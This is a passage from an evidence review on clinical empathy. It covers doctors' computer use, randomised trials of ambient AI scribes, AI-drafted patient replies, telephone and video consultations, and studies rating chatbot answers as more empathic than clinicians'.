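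A second experiment found an even bigger gap, but it is much less reliable. In *The Electronic Health Record System May Destroy The Empathy*, Nilipour Tabatabaei and Dormiani Tabatabaei (2023) showed 120 patients with blood cancers in Isfahan, Iran, two films of about four minutes, one of a consultation with a computer and one without, keeping the amount of eye contact equal. On a patient questionnaire scored from 24 to 120, the median empathy score was 86 without the computer and 59 with it. However, the paper gives the lowest possible score as both 24 and 60, and puts the threshold for statistical significance at 0.5, presumably meaning 0.05. *Digital compassion fatigue and digital empathy in healthcare* (Abou Hashish, 2026) describes a crossover study that fits this experiment, but cites the chatbot review by Howcroft and colleagues for it, which must be a mistake.

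The people who scored these films were patients, but not the ones in the consultation, so they count as proxy raters. They also judged a stranger from a few minutes of film. Haider warned that younger patients, or those more used to computers, might respond differently. In a real visit, the patient may benefit from what the doctor finds on the screen, such as the headache patient's uncollected tablets, but the viewers could not.

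### Real patients are more forgiving

Computers change how doctors talk. *A study of general practitioners' perspectives on electronic medical records systems* describes how Greatbatch and colleagues studied consultations in a Liverpool practice before and after desktop computers arrived. Doctors said little while using the computer, delayed answering until they had finished a task, paused in the middle of speaking, and abruptly changed the subject to collect information the system required. Patients often timed their remarks to avoid interrupting. This could plausibly lead patients to disclose less, because a patient waiting for a pause in the typing may never mention that he has stopped his treatment.

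It is harder to say whether patients are less satisfied as a result. Lincoln Daily News' *Doctors' use of computers during appointments leaves patients less satisfied* reports a study in which doctors who spent longer at the computer made less eye contact and had less satisfied patients. These doctors also corrected patients more often about their history or their drugs. Ratanawongsa, one of the researchers, said corrections can be useful, for instance when a patient is still taking a drug that the cardiologist wants stopped. Ratanawongsa also said that problems in a patient's care may both increase computer use and make the patient unhappy.

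Doctors also adjust their computer use to the patient. *Automatic Classification of Screen Gaze and Dialogue in Doctor-Patient-Computer Interactions* reports that Chan and colleagues found doctors spent half as much time on the computer when a consultation had a psychological component. Average screen time may therefore overstate how much attention upset patients lose to the computer.

Patients can notice the doctor looking at a screen without rating the doctor lower for it. In *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, actors played patients in 204 ordinary consultations with GPs and in another 204 where the GPs used software that supports diagnosis. The actors commented on the GP looking at the computer in 3% of the ordinary consultations and 15% of those with the software. One wrote that the technology "was in the way of his communication with me". Yet the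 actors' satisfaction scores did not differ between the two kinds of consultation, even on the questions about the depth of the relationship.

Doctors worry about the computer more than patients do. TechTarget reports a survey in which two-thirds of physicians thought that their use of electronic records harmed patients' experience, while 91% of patients said it had a positive effect. *Orthopedic Resident and Patient Perception of Electronic Medical Record Use*, a small study, found a similar split. Its 80 patients were mostly positive about the computer, but 47% of the trainee surgeons thought it was bad for the relationship and 26% thought it was good. Doctors know how often they lose track of the conversation while looking for a form, but patients may not notice. Patients may also be polite about their own doctor, and many have had no recent visit without a computer for comparison.

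The wider literature is also mixed. *Experience of introducing an electronic health records station* summarises Alkureishi and colleagues' review of 53 studies, which found that electronic records helped communication in some ways, such as by prompting questions, and hurt it in others, such as by interrupting speech.

The films are the better evidence that the computer causes patients to see less compassion, because nothing else differed between them. But the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary care, where patients know their doctor and benefit from the record. Even if it did, the back pain cohort suggests the effect on health would be small.

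### Does it help to share the screen?

In *Cancer patients' perceptions of physicians who use an integrated electronic health record*, Haider, Azhar and colleagues later tested whether doctors could use a computer without seeming cold. They again showed two films to 120 patients with advanced cancer, but this time the doctor used a computer in both. In one film, the doctor used it in the standard way. In the other, the doctor positioned the screen well, introduced the computer to the patient, typed without interrupting the conversation, and used the record to explain things.

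The second approach improved the median compassion score from 12 to 5, again counting only the first film each patient saw. Of all the patients, 58% preferred the doctor who used it and 18% preferred the standard doctor. A score of 5 is also better than the 9 that the notepad doctor got in the earlier trial. The two trials are not closely comparable, though, because the standard computer user also scored much better in the later one (12 instead of 20), which suggests that the scores depend a good deal on the particular film. Still, this result makes it hard to argue that a computer must make a doctor seem cold.

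Because the films differed in four ways at once, the trial can't show whether moving the screen is enough. Wachter told Ingram that some doctors arrange themselves, the patient and the computer in a triangle so that the patient can see the screen too, and that this has worked "to varying degrees". Many doctors don't try this; Alkureishi and colleagues found low rates of screen sharing.

This trial gives another reason to be wary of the Isfahan experiment. Two p-values in the Isfahan paper, 0.0009 for empathy and 0.0172 for the preferences of highly educated patients, are almost the same as those for the matching results here (0.0009 and 0.0171), although the two studies compared different things. That may be a coincidence, but the Texas trial is the safer evidence against the computer.

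Doctors may be able to learn these habits quickly. *A Systematic Review of Educational Interventions and Their Impact on Empathy* describes a trial by LoSasso and colleagues, who randomly assigned 70 medical students to either an hour of training in using electronic records with patients or no training. Actors playing patients rated the trained students higher, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The students' self-reported empathy, measured on the Jefferson Scale, did not change.

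### The argument from freed time

Good habits make the typing less intrusive, but the doctor still has to do it. Warraich, Califf and Krumholz (2018), in *The digital transformation of medicine can revitalize the patient-clinician relationship*, argue that software should do the typing instead. They report that doctors typically spend more time on "desktop medicine" than face to face with patients, and that about two-thirds of that desktop time goes on writing notes. Clinic visits have become longer, but patients' problems have become more complicated even faster, so there is less time to build trust. If software could turn the conversation into a note, clinicians would get some of that time back.

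The cardiologist Eric Topol's 2019 book, *Deep Medicine*, is subtitled *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Healthcare Human Again*. Wachter was also optimistic, predicting in 2018 that the computer would stop being a major problem in three to five years, thanks to digital scribes.

The argument holds only if the software saves time, clinicians spend that time on patients, and patients notice. A clinician who finishes her notes sooner might instead see more patients or go home earlier, which could be good without making anyone's care warmer. Warraich and colleagues say that better human contact will take considerable planning, and that designers should not aim merely for efficiency.

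A weaker version of the argument is that AI can give attention back without saving time, because a doctor who is not typing can look at the patient. If so, the best evidence would be where doctors look and what patients say about it, rather than minutes saved.

### How much time do scribes save?

A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), tested two commercial scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla. For two months, 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties used one of the scribes or carried on writing notes as usual. Compared with usual care, the changes were:

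| Outcome | DAX Copilot (95% interval) | Nabla (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to 5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and work environment (10 to 50, higher is better) | 2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | 2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to 0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to 0.01) |

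Nabla saved a little time and DAX saved no detectable time, but the intervals overlap too much to show that Nabla is the better product. The averages understate the benefit per scribed visit because physicians used the scribes in only about three in ten visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes for those visits by about a third.

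Physicians' self-reported burnout fell about as much with DAX as with Nabla, even though DAX saved no measurable time, so saved time can't be the main reason. Perhaps correcting a draft is less tiring than writing a note from memory. The physicians also knew whether they had a scribe, and getting a promising new tool may have led them to answer the survey more positively. Physicians reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, so they still had to read every draft carefully.

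A smaller randomised trial in Wisconsin had similar results. Consultant360 reports that 66 practitioners started using a scribe at randomly assigned points over 24 weeks. With the scribe, they spent about 22 minutes less on documentation each day and felt less exhausted. Their professional fulfilment rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance. *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, from the University of Wisconsin's health system, UW Health, describes the result as a reduction in burnout.

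In the largest study, which was not randomised, Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe, and compared how the two groups' working time changed. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. They spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, so they may have used some of the saved time for other work in the record. TechTarget reports larger savings in record time for primary care clinicians (25 minutes) and for clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits (21.3 minutes). Heavy users may differ from other clinicians in ways that also affect their time, so this doesn't prove that everyone would save more by using a scribe more.

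Scribes have not clearly reduced after-hours work, which is a large part of what doctors resent about electronic records. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports no significant change in after-hours work among the clinicians in the five-centre study. By contrast, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that after 30 days with a scribe, 263 clinicians in six health systems spent less time documenting after hours, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so the improvement could partly reflect a quieter month or the tool's novelty.

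*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, gives an SMD of −0.24 for documentation time, but the interval runs from −1.10 to 0.61, so scribes could save a lot of time or add work. The prediction intervals for burnout include the possibility of no effect, so a clinic that introduces a scribe can't count on an improvement even if the average clinic sees one. The two trials and the five-centre study make a small time saving likely in the American clinics that have tried these tools, but they don't support the idea that scribes free up large parts of the day.

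### Where does the time go?

Even if clinicians gave all of the saved time to patients, 13.4 minutes divided among 24 patients (eight hours of 20-minute appointments) would give each about 34 seconds. Primary care clinicians saved 25 minutes, or about a minute per patient. A minute can matter, since it may be long enough to ask how things are at home, but it is not the transformation that Topol's subtitle describes.

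Clinicians spent some of the saved time on additional patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that adopters saw an extra half a patient a week. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save about 40 minutes of record time, and half a visit would take 10 to 15 minutes of that if visits last 20 to 30 minutes. The rest could have gone to longer conversations, other paperwork or breaks. How employers divide the saved time will matter more if the tools improve.

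In the same announcement, the study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Her view fits the UCLA result for DAX, and it leaves open the weaker version of the argument, that a scribe changes what the visit is like without making it longer.

The evidence that AI gives patients back their clinicians' attention comes mostly from clinicians. The 263 clinicians in the before-and-after study reported that they could give patients more focused attention. They may be right, but physicians' ratings of their own empathy barely correlate with their patients' ratings, and there is no obvious reason to trust their reports about attention more. Time spent in the record and burnout scores can't show whether patients get more attention either.

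*Ambient Digital Scribes Populating Clinical Notes* proposes a much better test. The investigators plan to audio-record clinicians before they receive a scribe, and to analyse recorded visits for empathic responses and for remarks that reflect back what the patient has said. They also plan to measure how much empathy patients perceive. Audio can show whether a doctor who isn't typing responds when a patient mentions that their wife has moved out, though it can't show where the doctor is looking.

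### Do patients notice?

The UCLA trial's listed outcomes are the time physicians spent on notes and the physicians' answers to surveys. It did not ask patients anything. In Wisconsin, the two main outcomes were also clinicians' reports about themselves. This lack of focus on patients is odd, because people often recommend scribes as good for patients.

The UCLA team has since tried to fill it. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), a registry entry, calls the effect on patients a "critical evidence gap" and describes a plan to study this using surveys patients had already completed after their visits. Patients rated whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The entry, last edited in January 2026, lists no results.

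The team's average will understate a scribe's effect in the visits where doctors use it. The analysis compares physicians who were offered a scribe with those who were not, and those offered one used it in only about 30% of visits. If a scribe raised the communication score by three points in those visits and had no effect in the others, the overall difference would be about one point.

Observational studies suggest that any benefit is small. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) analysed surveys from 8,120 outpatients at Emory University. Patients whose clinician used a scribe were slightly more satisfied with how long the clinician seemed to spend with them (odds ratio 1.13). This converts to an SMD of about 0.07, or a 52% chance that a random patient with a scribe would be more satisfied than a random patient without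 one. Ratings of communication, attention, the overall interaction, understanding of health information and the summary after the visit did not detectably differ.

That one positive result could easily be luck. With six independent questions and no real effect on any of them, there is about a 26% chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05. The chance is lower here because patients' answers to such questions tend to be correlated, but the p-value of 0.033 was not far below that threshold. The paper's conclusion also describes the finding as better "perceived attention", but the positive result was for a question about time, and the separate question on attention showed no difference.

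*Patient Perspectives on Ambient AI* (2026), a conference presentation on about 50,000 patient surveys, reports no significant link between the use of an AI scribe and how likely patients were to recommend the service. This is an imprecise measure of how doctors treat patients, since recommendations can also depend on things like parking, but a large improvement in that treatment should have affected it.

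Human scribes have not produced an obvious improvement either. *Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters* compared ratings of the doctor's communication from 19 patients whose visit included a scribe and 15 whose visit did not, and found no significant difference. The study was tiny, and 21 of the 34 patients gave the top answer to all 14 questions, which left little room for a scribe to improve the ratings. Surveys of AI scribes may have the same problem.

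These results are hard to reconcile with the filmed consultations. If using a computer lowers a doctor's perceived compassion by 0.7 standard deviations, patients should notice a big difference when a scribe takes over the notes. The one difference in the Emory surveys was about a tenth of that size. Part of the explanation may be that a scribe only writes the note, so the doctor still turns to the screen to read results and order tests. The surveys may also be too crude, or have too many top scores, to detect a change in warmth. But the simplest explanation is that patients in real visits never minded the typing as much as the films suggest, so AI had less to restore.

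The surveys are more reassuring about harm. Patients at Emory did not rate visits with a scribe worse on any of the six questions. Using a scribe does not seem to make doctors colder, or noticeably warmer.

### Drafted replies

Clinicians also do a lot of writing between visits, answering messages that patients send through online portals. AI-drafted replies are meant to reduce that work. In a review, Abou Hashish describes two American quality-improvement studies in which the drafts eased the burden on clinicians. When a message was emotionally difficult, having an "empathy-infused draft" to start from also helped them get past writer's block. In one of the studies, the drafts were rated favourably for empathy and readability.

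AI drafts can lighten clinicians' burden without saving them time. Clinicians have to read every draft, but they save writing time only when a draft is usable. Suppose a draft takes 15 seconds to read, and a usable one saves 60 seconds of writing. If clinicians use one draft in five, they save an average of 12 seconds of writing per message, which is less than the 15 seconds they spend reading. They would have to use one in four to break even. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any drafting tool, so a tool can produce some excellent replies and still slow clinicians down.

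Errors in AI-drafted replies take up more of the clinician's time. A clinician can delete an obviously wrong reply in a few seconds, but a fluent reply with one wrong detail, such as a dose from an old prescription, takes much longer because the clinician has to open the record to check it. If nobody checks, the error could harm the patient. Abou Hashish warns that careless use of AI can lead clinicians to rely too much on automated answers, and a kind tone may add to that risk by making a draft look finished.

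A drafted reply also takes over some of the work of attending to the patient, whereas a scribe takes over clerical work so that the clinician can attend to the patient. A doctor who reads a frightened message, thinks about who sent it and changes the draft to suit that person is still doing most of what clinical empathy requires. But if the doctor only glances at the draft before sending it, the message may be just as warm even though the doctor hasn't understood the patient. Patients may feel differently about such a message if they learn that AI wrote it, but the more immediate danger is that the doctor misses something. If the man with headaches had written to ask for a stronger painkiller, a draft could have included sympathetic words about his pain, but the doctor would still have needed to notice that he was no longer collecting his blood pressure tablets.

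## Is empathy lost when the consultation moves to telephone or video?

Patients give doctors slightly lower empathy scores by telephone than in person. Video does well in planned care with a clinician the patient has already met, and worse in short visits with an unfamiliar doctor. The clearer danger of remote care is that the clinician can't examine the patient, which could cause harm even if the clinician is just as empathetic.

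### What a call takes away, and what it adds

A telephone call removes sight, touch and the physical examination. Video restores the face but shows little of the posture, and it makes eye contact awkward, because a doctor who looks at the patient's face on the screen isn't looking into the camera. Both also remove the minutes around the consultation, such as the walk from the waiting room, when a patient may mention something he hadn't planned to.

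The patients interviewed for *Remote consultations in primary care* mostly described good communication, but they felt that it relied more on words because there was less to see. One called remote consultations "less human". Another said that "the patient needs to be touched" for the doctor to understand where a pain is and how bad it is. Her complaint is partly about diagnosis and partly about empathy, since a doctor who presses on a sore abdomen learns about the pain and also shows the patient that it is being taken seriously.

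Remote consultations also have advantages besides saving the journey. In *The Use of Telehealth for Psychological Counselling of Vulnerable Adult Patients*, psychologists who counselled people with diabetes or rheumatic disease by video found that they could see something of the patient's daily life. They also expected to reach people who turned down counselling because they already had too many hospital appointments. *Review of the current empirical literature on using videoconferencing* describes therapists who treated obsessive-compulsive disorder by video. They could watch patients face their fears where those fears normally arose, and could involve the family.

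Some patients also find it easier to talk from a distance. *Understanding Components of Therapeutic Alliance and Well-Being* cites studies in which video therapy seemed less threatening than meeting in person, made difficult feelings easier to disclose and made the relationship between patient and therapist more equal. The man with headaches might find it easier to admit from his own kitchen that he had stopped taking his tablets, if nobody else could hear. So it's hard to predict whether remote patients will say less or more.

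### Empathy seems to matter as much by telephone

The most detailed evidence on telephone calls comes from a postal survey of patients at 12 Scottish general practices. The researchers wrote to 6,291 adults who had consulted a GP in the previous 30 days, and 17% replied. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* analyses the answers of 369 patients who had spoken to the GP by telephone and 654 who had gone in person. It dates the survey to 2018, apparently by mistake. An earlier paper on the same survey, *Patients’ experiences of GP consultations* (Sweeney, Donaghy and colleagues, 2024), reports that the questionnaires were posted in August and September 2022, and 2018 is the year of the GP contract that the researchers were evaluating. The 2022 date means that the survey describes telephone care after the pandemic had made it routine.

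Among telephone patients, those who gave their GP a high CARE score had 6.4 times the odds of good enablement of those who gave a low score (95% interval 3.5 to 11.8). The odds ratio for face-to-face patients was almost the same, at 6.2 (3.9 to 9.9). For improvement in symptoms, the odds ratios were 5.7 by telephone and 4.3 in person, with widely overlapping intervals. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, deprivation, general health, disability, and anxiety and depression.

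The paper's conclusion that greater empathy benefits patients as much by telephone as in person is too strong, because the same patients rated both the doctor and the outcome. But the results count against the idea that patients on the telephone only want a quick answer and don't care how the doctor treats them.

The odds ratios can't show whether patients get as much empathy by telephone as in person. Each one measures how closely enablement follows empathy within one kind of consultation, regardless of the average level of empathy. If every GP scored ten points lower for empathy on the telephone than in person, the patients of the warmest GPs might still do better than the patients of the coldest, and the odds ratio for telephone calls could still be 6.4.

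Another result hints that something is lost by telephone. On the CARE item about "really listening", 13.8% of telephone patients ticked "not applicable", compared with 0.8% of face-to-face patients. The researchers suggest that telephone patients may have taken the doctor's listening for granted, or may have been unable to judge it without seeing the doctor. If they were unable to judge it, the CARE Measure works least well on the telephone for one of the things people most fear losing.

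Telephone patients also discussed fewer problems than face-to-face patients, an average of 1.43 against 1.68. This could be because patients say less on the telephone or because practices use it for simpler requests. There is little sign that patients saved their emotional troubles for face-to-face visits, since about 12% of consultations of each kind covered both a physical problem and a psychological or social one.

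### Do patients perceive less empathy?

In Sweeney and colleagues' direct comparison, the mean CARE score was 40.7 for face-to-face consultations and 38.6 for telephone calls. The SMD was about 0.2, which means a random face-to-face patient would have a 56% chance of giving a higher score than a random telephone patient. Telephone patients also reported less enablement and slightly less satisfaction, but their symptoms did not improve detectably less than those of face-to-face patients.

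Almost all of the gap came from remote and rural areas:

| Area | CARE score in person | CARE score by telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Remote and rural | 41.5 | 36.5 |
| Affluent urban | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| Deprived urban | 39.0 | 38.6 |

Sweeney and colleagues warn that the urban samples may have been too small to reveal a difference. Still, the rural gap is about 4.6 points larger than the urban one, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 7.7 calculated from the published averages, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Rural patients may know their GP better and so miss more when they can't see her in person. But only four of the practices were rural, and one or two GPs with a brusque telephone manner could account for much of the difference.

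The survey also does not show that the telephone caused the lower scores. Patients were not randomly assigned to a call or a visit, and some who got a call may have resented not having a visit. Even if telephone calls did reduce empathy, the loss should do little harm on average. Based on the American back pain cohort, a loss of 2.1 CARE points would correspond to only about 0.03 points more pain on a ten-point scale.

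In *Empathy Unmasked*, Burk, Stroh and colleagues (2024) randomised patients at the emergency department of a Texas cancer hospital. A doctor in a mask and other protective equipment first examined each patient in person. Then 53 patients heard their test results from a doctor in the room, still in protective equipment, and 53 heard them by video from a doctor without a mask. The mean CARE scores were 45.0 in person and 44.4 by video, a difference of 0.58 points (95% interval −2.10 to 3.30).

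This result is only partly reassuring, because the interval includes a loss as large as the 2.1 points in Scotland. The trial also compared video visits without masks to in-person visits with masks. Masks can lower empathy scores, so video might have done worse against an ordinary visit. Another 67 patients refused to take part because they preferred to talk face to face, so the participants were probably more comfortable with video than most patients. Scores did vary significantly between doctors, which suggests that a patient's experience depended more on the doctor than on whether the visit was by video or in person.

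A much larger survey in Stockholm had less favourable results for video. Söderberg, Bonn and colleagues (2024), in *Visit Experience and Fulfillment of Care Needs in Primary Care*, surveyed 3,315 people who had consulted a doctor in person, by video or by typed chat. In-person patients gave the best ratings for being listened to, being treated with care and trusting the doctor. Video patients gave the worst ratings on those three questions, and also on having enough time and getting the care they needed.

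Chat patients gave the best ratings of any group for having enough time and getting the care they needed, even though chat removes the face and the voice as well as touch. This suggests that missing cues were not the main problem, because chat should then have done worst. However, 55% of chat patients were not worried at all when they made the appointment, compared with 32% of video patients and 28% of in-person patients, so chat may simply have attracted people with easier problems.

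The poor result for video may be largely due to short visits and unfamiliar doctors, which could make in-person care feel impersonal too. Only 32% of video visits lasted ten minutes or more, compared with 87% of in-person visits. The video patients also used national online services instead of their usual clinic, so most had probably never met the doctor.

### Palliative care by video

Palliative care, which aims to relieve the suffering of people with serious illness, is a hard test for video because so much of it is conversation about fear, family and death. *Telehealth vs In-Person Early Palliative Care for Patients With Advanced Lung Cancer* (Greer, Temel and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial, REACH PC. At 22 American cancer centres, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 patients with recently diagnosed advanced lung cancer to see a palliative care clinician about every four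 weeks, either in person or by video. Patients in the video group had their first visit in person to get to know the clinician, and the researchers lent a tablet to anyone without a suitable device.

When a trial finds no significant difference between two treatments, they may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. To address this, researchers running a *non-inferiority* trial decide beforehand on the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. They call the new treatment non-inferior only if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large. An *equivalence* trial, such as REACH PC, must also rule out an equally large gain.

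Greer and colleagues measured quality of life after 24 weeks on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 136, and set the margin at 4 points. That is about half the benefit that palliative care had shown over usual care in their earlier trial (7.5 points), and less than the 6 points that they regard as meaningful to patients. If *d* is the video group's mean minus the in-person group's mean, the two standards are:

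- non-inferiority: the lower limit of the interval for *d* is above −4
- equivalence: the lower limit is above −4 and the upper limit is below 4

The means were 99.7 for video and 97.7 for in-person care, so the difference, *d*, was 2.0, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 3.9. Video met both standards. Only the lower limit bears on whether video harms patients, and it is far above −4. Video came closest to failing at the upper limit because its patients did slightly better.

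The groups also had similar levels of anxiety, depression and satisfaction with their care, and both rated their relationship with the clinician highly. The one clear loss was that a relative or friend attended only 36.6% of palliative care visits in the video group, compared with 49.7% in the in-person group. The researchers had expected the opposite, since relatives could join a video call from anywhere. They suggest that many patients needed someone to drive them to the clinic, and the driver then stayed for the visit.

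The study has three limitations. About a third of the surviving patients did not complete the questionnaire in time, although analyses that accounted for missing answers still supported video. Nearly a third of the video group's visits took place in person, some because a clinician or patient asked for it. Because the first visit was always supposed to be in person, Greer and colleagues tested whether video can sustain a relationship but not whether it can start one. The psychologists who counselled patients with diabetes and rheumatic disease came to like video, but they also insisted on holding the first session in person.

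### Psychotherapy by video and telephone

In psychotherapy, the relationship is part of the treatment. Researchers measure it as the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. *The therapeutic alliance during remotely delivered therapy* (Tyrrell, Bucci and Berry, 2025) notes that many therapists still worry that remote sessions weaken this alliance.

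Ratings of the therapeutic alliance don't show a loss when psychotherapy moves to video. *Therapeutic alliance in videoconferencing psychotherapy compared to psychotherapy in person* (2023) pooled 18 publications and found a standardized mean difference of −0.09 when patients rated the alliance (95% interval −0.26 to 0.07) and 0.04 when therapists did (−0.17 to 0.25), so any average difference is likely to be small. *The Effects of Switching to Video Therapy on In-Session Processes in Psychotherapy* also found no harm to the alliance when patients and therapists moved to video during the pandemic.

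The evidence on symptoms is less precise. *Comparing Video-Based and Face-to-Face Psychotherapy* (2026) pooled 12 randomised trials with 900 patients, excluding telephone therapy and any treatment with more than a third of its sessions in person. The SMD was −0.09, very slightly favouring face-to-face therapy, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 0.33. The reviewers took 0.2 as the smallest difference that matters, so video could be clearly worse, clearly better or about the same. They acknowledge that the review does not establish non-inferiority, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

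One trial in the review tested an intensive form of psychodynamic therapy on patients in Iran with medically unexplained pain. The therapy worked face to face but not by video, and the trial's investigators blamed the lack of direct eye contact. Without this trial, the pooled SMD moves from −0.09 to 0.03. The other 11 trials all tested cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and about half of the 12 treated post-traumatic stress disorder. CBT has a clear structure and set exercises, so it may lose less over video than a therapy that depends on the therapist noticing small signs of emotion. A single trial can't establish that, particularly as it was also the only one to focus on medically unexplained pain.

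The estimate for depression is more precise. Scott, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth v. face-to-face provision of care to patients with depression*, pooled nine trials with 1,268 patients who had similar care either in person or by telephone or video. The SMD for the severity of depression just after treatment was −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13), so a difference larger than 0.2 in either direction is unlikely. *Telehealth Versus Face-to-face Psychotherapy for Less Common Mental Health Conditions* reports a similar result just after treatment, 0.05 (−0.17 to 0.27), but its follow-up results come from only 65 to 106 patients at each point, so they are weak evidence on whether the benefits last.

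Telephone therapy did worse than face-to-face therapy in at least one trial. *Tele‐medicine and improvement of mental health problems in COVID‐19 pandemic* describes how Mohr and colleagues gave CBT to 325 people with major depression in the Chicago area, either by telephone or face to face. Both groups improved, but the face-to-face patients ended up less depressed. The pooled figure for depression combines telephone and video, so it could hide a small disadvantage of the telephone.

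### Missed diagnoses

Therapy and palliative care visits consist largely of talking, and the patients in these trials already had a diagnosis. A GP often has to make the diagnosis, which may require feeling a lump or listening to a chest. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* cites studies that report a higher risk of diagnostic error by telephone than face to face, but also evidence that telephone care can be as effective. Söderberg and colleagues cite research in which online services like those in Stockholm provided care of lower clinical quality and led to more follow-up visits, but add that this may not apply to remote visits with a patient's regular provider. It is uncertain how many diagnoses are missed in remote care.

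Psychiatry offers a partial test, because psychiatrists usually rely more on conversation than on physical examination. *Telepsychiatry* summarises small randomised trials that compared diagnoses made by video with diagnoses made in person. Agreement was 75% among in-patients, 76% among general out-patients and 92% for autism, and ranged from 69% to 96% in two samples of children and adolescents. Two psychiatrists who meet the same patient in person may also disagree, so 75% agreement does not mean that a quarter of the video diagnoses were wrong. The research on telephone assessment was too poor to support any conclusion.

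The diagnostic risk of remote consultations in general practice probably comes more from the lack of a physical examination than from lost empathy. Empathy scores differ little between telephone and face-to-face consultations, and video has done well in the kinds of care that depend least on touch, such as therapy and palliative care. This evidence is indirect, since the results for therapy and palliative care come from trials and much of the evidence on general practice does not. Short visits and unfamiliar doctors could also lead to errors, whether or not the doctor can examine the patient.

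The two kinds of loss can also combine. By telephone, a sympathetic GP could learn that the man with headaches had stopped his tablets but not that his blood pressure was dangerously high. A hurried GP might never ask about his life at home and so never hear about the tablets, which could happen just as easily in the consulting room. Interviews with 30 patients in *Primary care transformation in Scotland* suggest that people want to avoid both losses. Most spoke well of the nurses, pharmacists and other staff who now handle many consultations, but they still wanted a GP they knew for anything that might be serious, and they wanted longer face-to-face appointments.

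## Are chatbots' answers more empathic than clinicians' answers?

When people compare written answers without knowing who wrote them, they usually rate chatbots' answers as more empathic than clinicians'. The gap is widest for questions from public forums. It is smaller, and sometimes reversed, when clinicians write to their own patients.

### ChatGPT against Reddit's doctors

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, tested ChatGPT about three weeks after its release. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer strangers' questions, because ChatGPT did not meet the American privacy rules that apply to messages from real clinics. They gave each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and removed phrases that would identify its answers as a chatbot's.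 For each question, three members of a team of five clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, scored both the doctor's answer and ChatGPT's.

The clinicians rated 45.1% (about 88) of the chatbot's answers as empathic or very empathic, compared with 4.6% (about 9) of the physicians' answers. The clinicians also preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of comparisons.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that would need urgent care, and said that blindness was unlikely. The physician's answer received an average empathy score of 2.33, and the chatbot's received 4.67.

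The chatbot also scored higher for the quality of its information, but that result is less convincing. Another person had swallowed a toothpick. The physician thought it had probably reached the intestines, while the chatbot said that a person with no symptoms could safely assume it had passed right through. That reassurance is doubtful, because a toothpick that hasn't caused pain yet may still be in the body. The raters still gave the chatbot 4.67 for quality and the physician 3.33. The chatbot's kind tone may have made its advice look better than it was, even to clinicians.

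### What fifteen studies found

Howcroft and colleagues found that AI scored significantly higher than human clinicians for empathy in 13 of the 15 studies they reviewed, all from 2023 and 2024. Clinicians scored higher in the other two, both in dermatology. Thirteen of the 15 studies had usable figures, and their pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20). By the usual conversion, a random AI answer has about a 73% chance (65% to 80%) of being rated more empathic than a random human one.

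Results varied widely between studies, and an estimated 97% of that variation was due to real differences rather than chance (I² = 97%). The individual SMDs ranged from −0.99, in a comparison of GPT-3.5 with dermatologists, to 2.08, in a comparison of GPT-4 with hospital staff answering complaints. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03, but given their spread, another study of the same kind could plausibly get anything from about −0.1 to 2.1. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with an interval that included zero. The paper is inconsistent about whether it pooled two of the studies, but its count of 13 includes both.

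Much of the variation may come from the human side of the comparison. Doctors on a forum are answering strangers, unpaid, with no records and no prospect of seeing the person again. Howcroft and colleagues note that in only two of the 15 studies did clinicians answer their own patients with access to their records. Grouping the 13 pooled results by setting gives this picture:

| Setting | Studies | SMDs (positive favours AI) | Unweighted average |
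|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from public forums | 5 | 0.80 to 1.91 | 1.31 |
| Other comparisons | 6 | 0.15 to 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Clinicians answering their own patients | 2 | −0.99 and 0.48 | −0.26 |

Two studies are too few to show that chatbots' answers are less empathic than those of clinicians who know the patient, and the groups also differ in specialty, raters and AI model. But the pattern is a good reason not to apply the 73% figure to a patient's own doctor.

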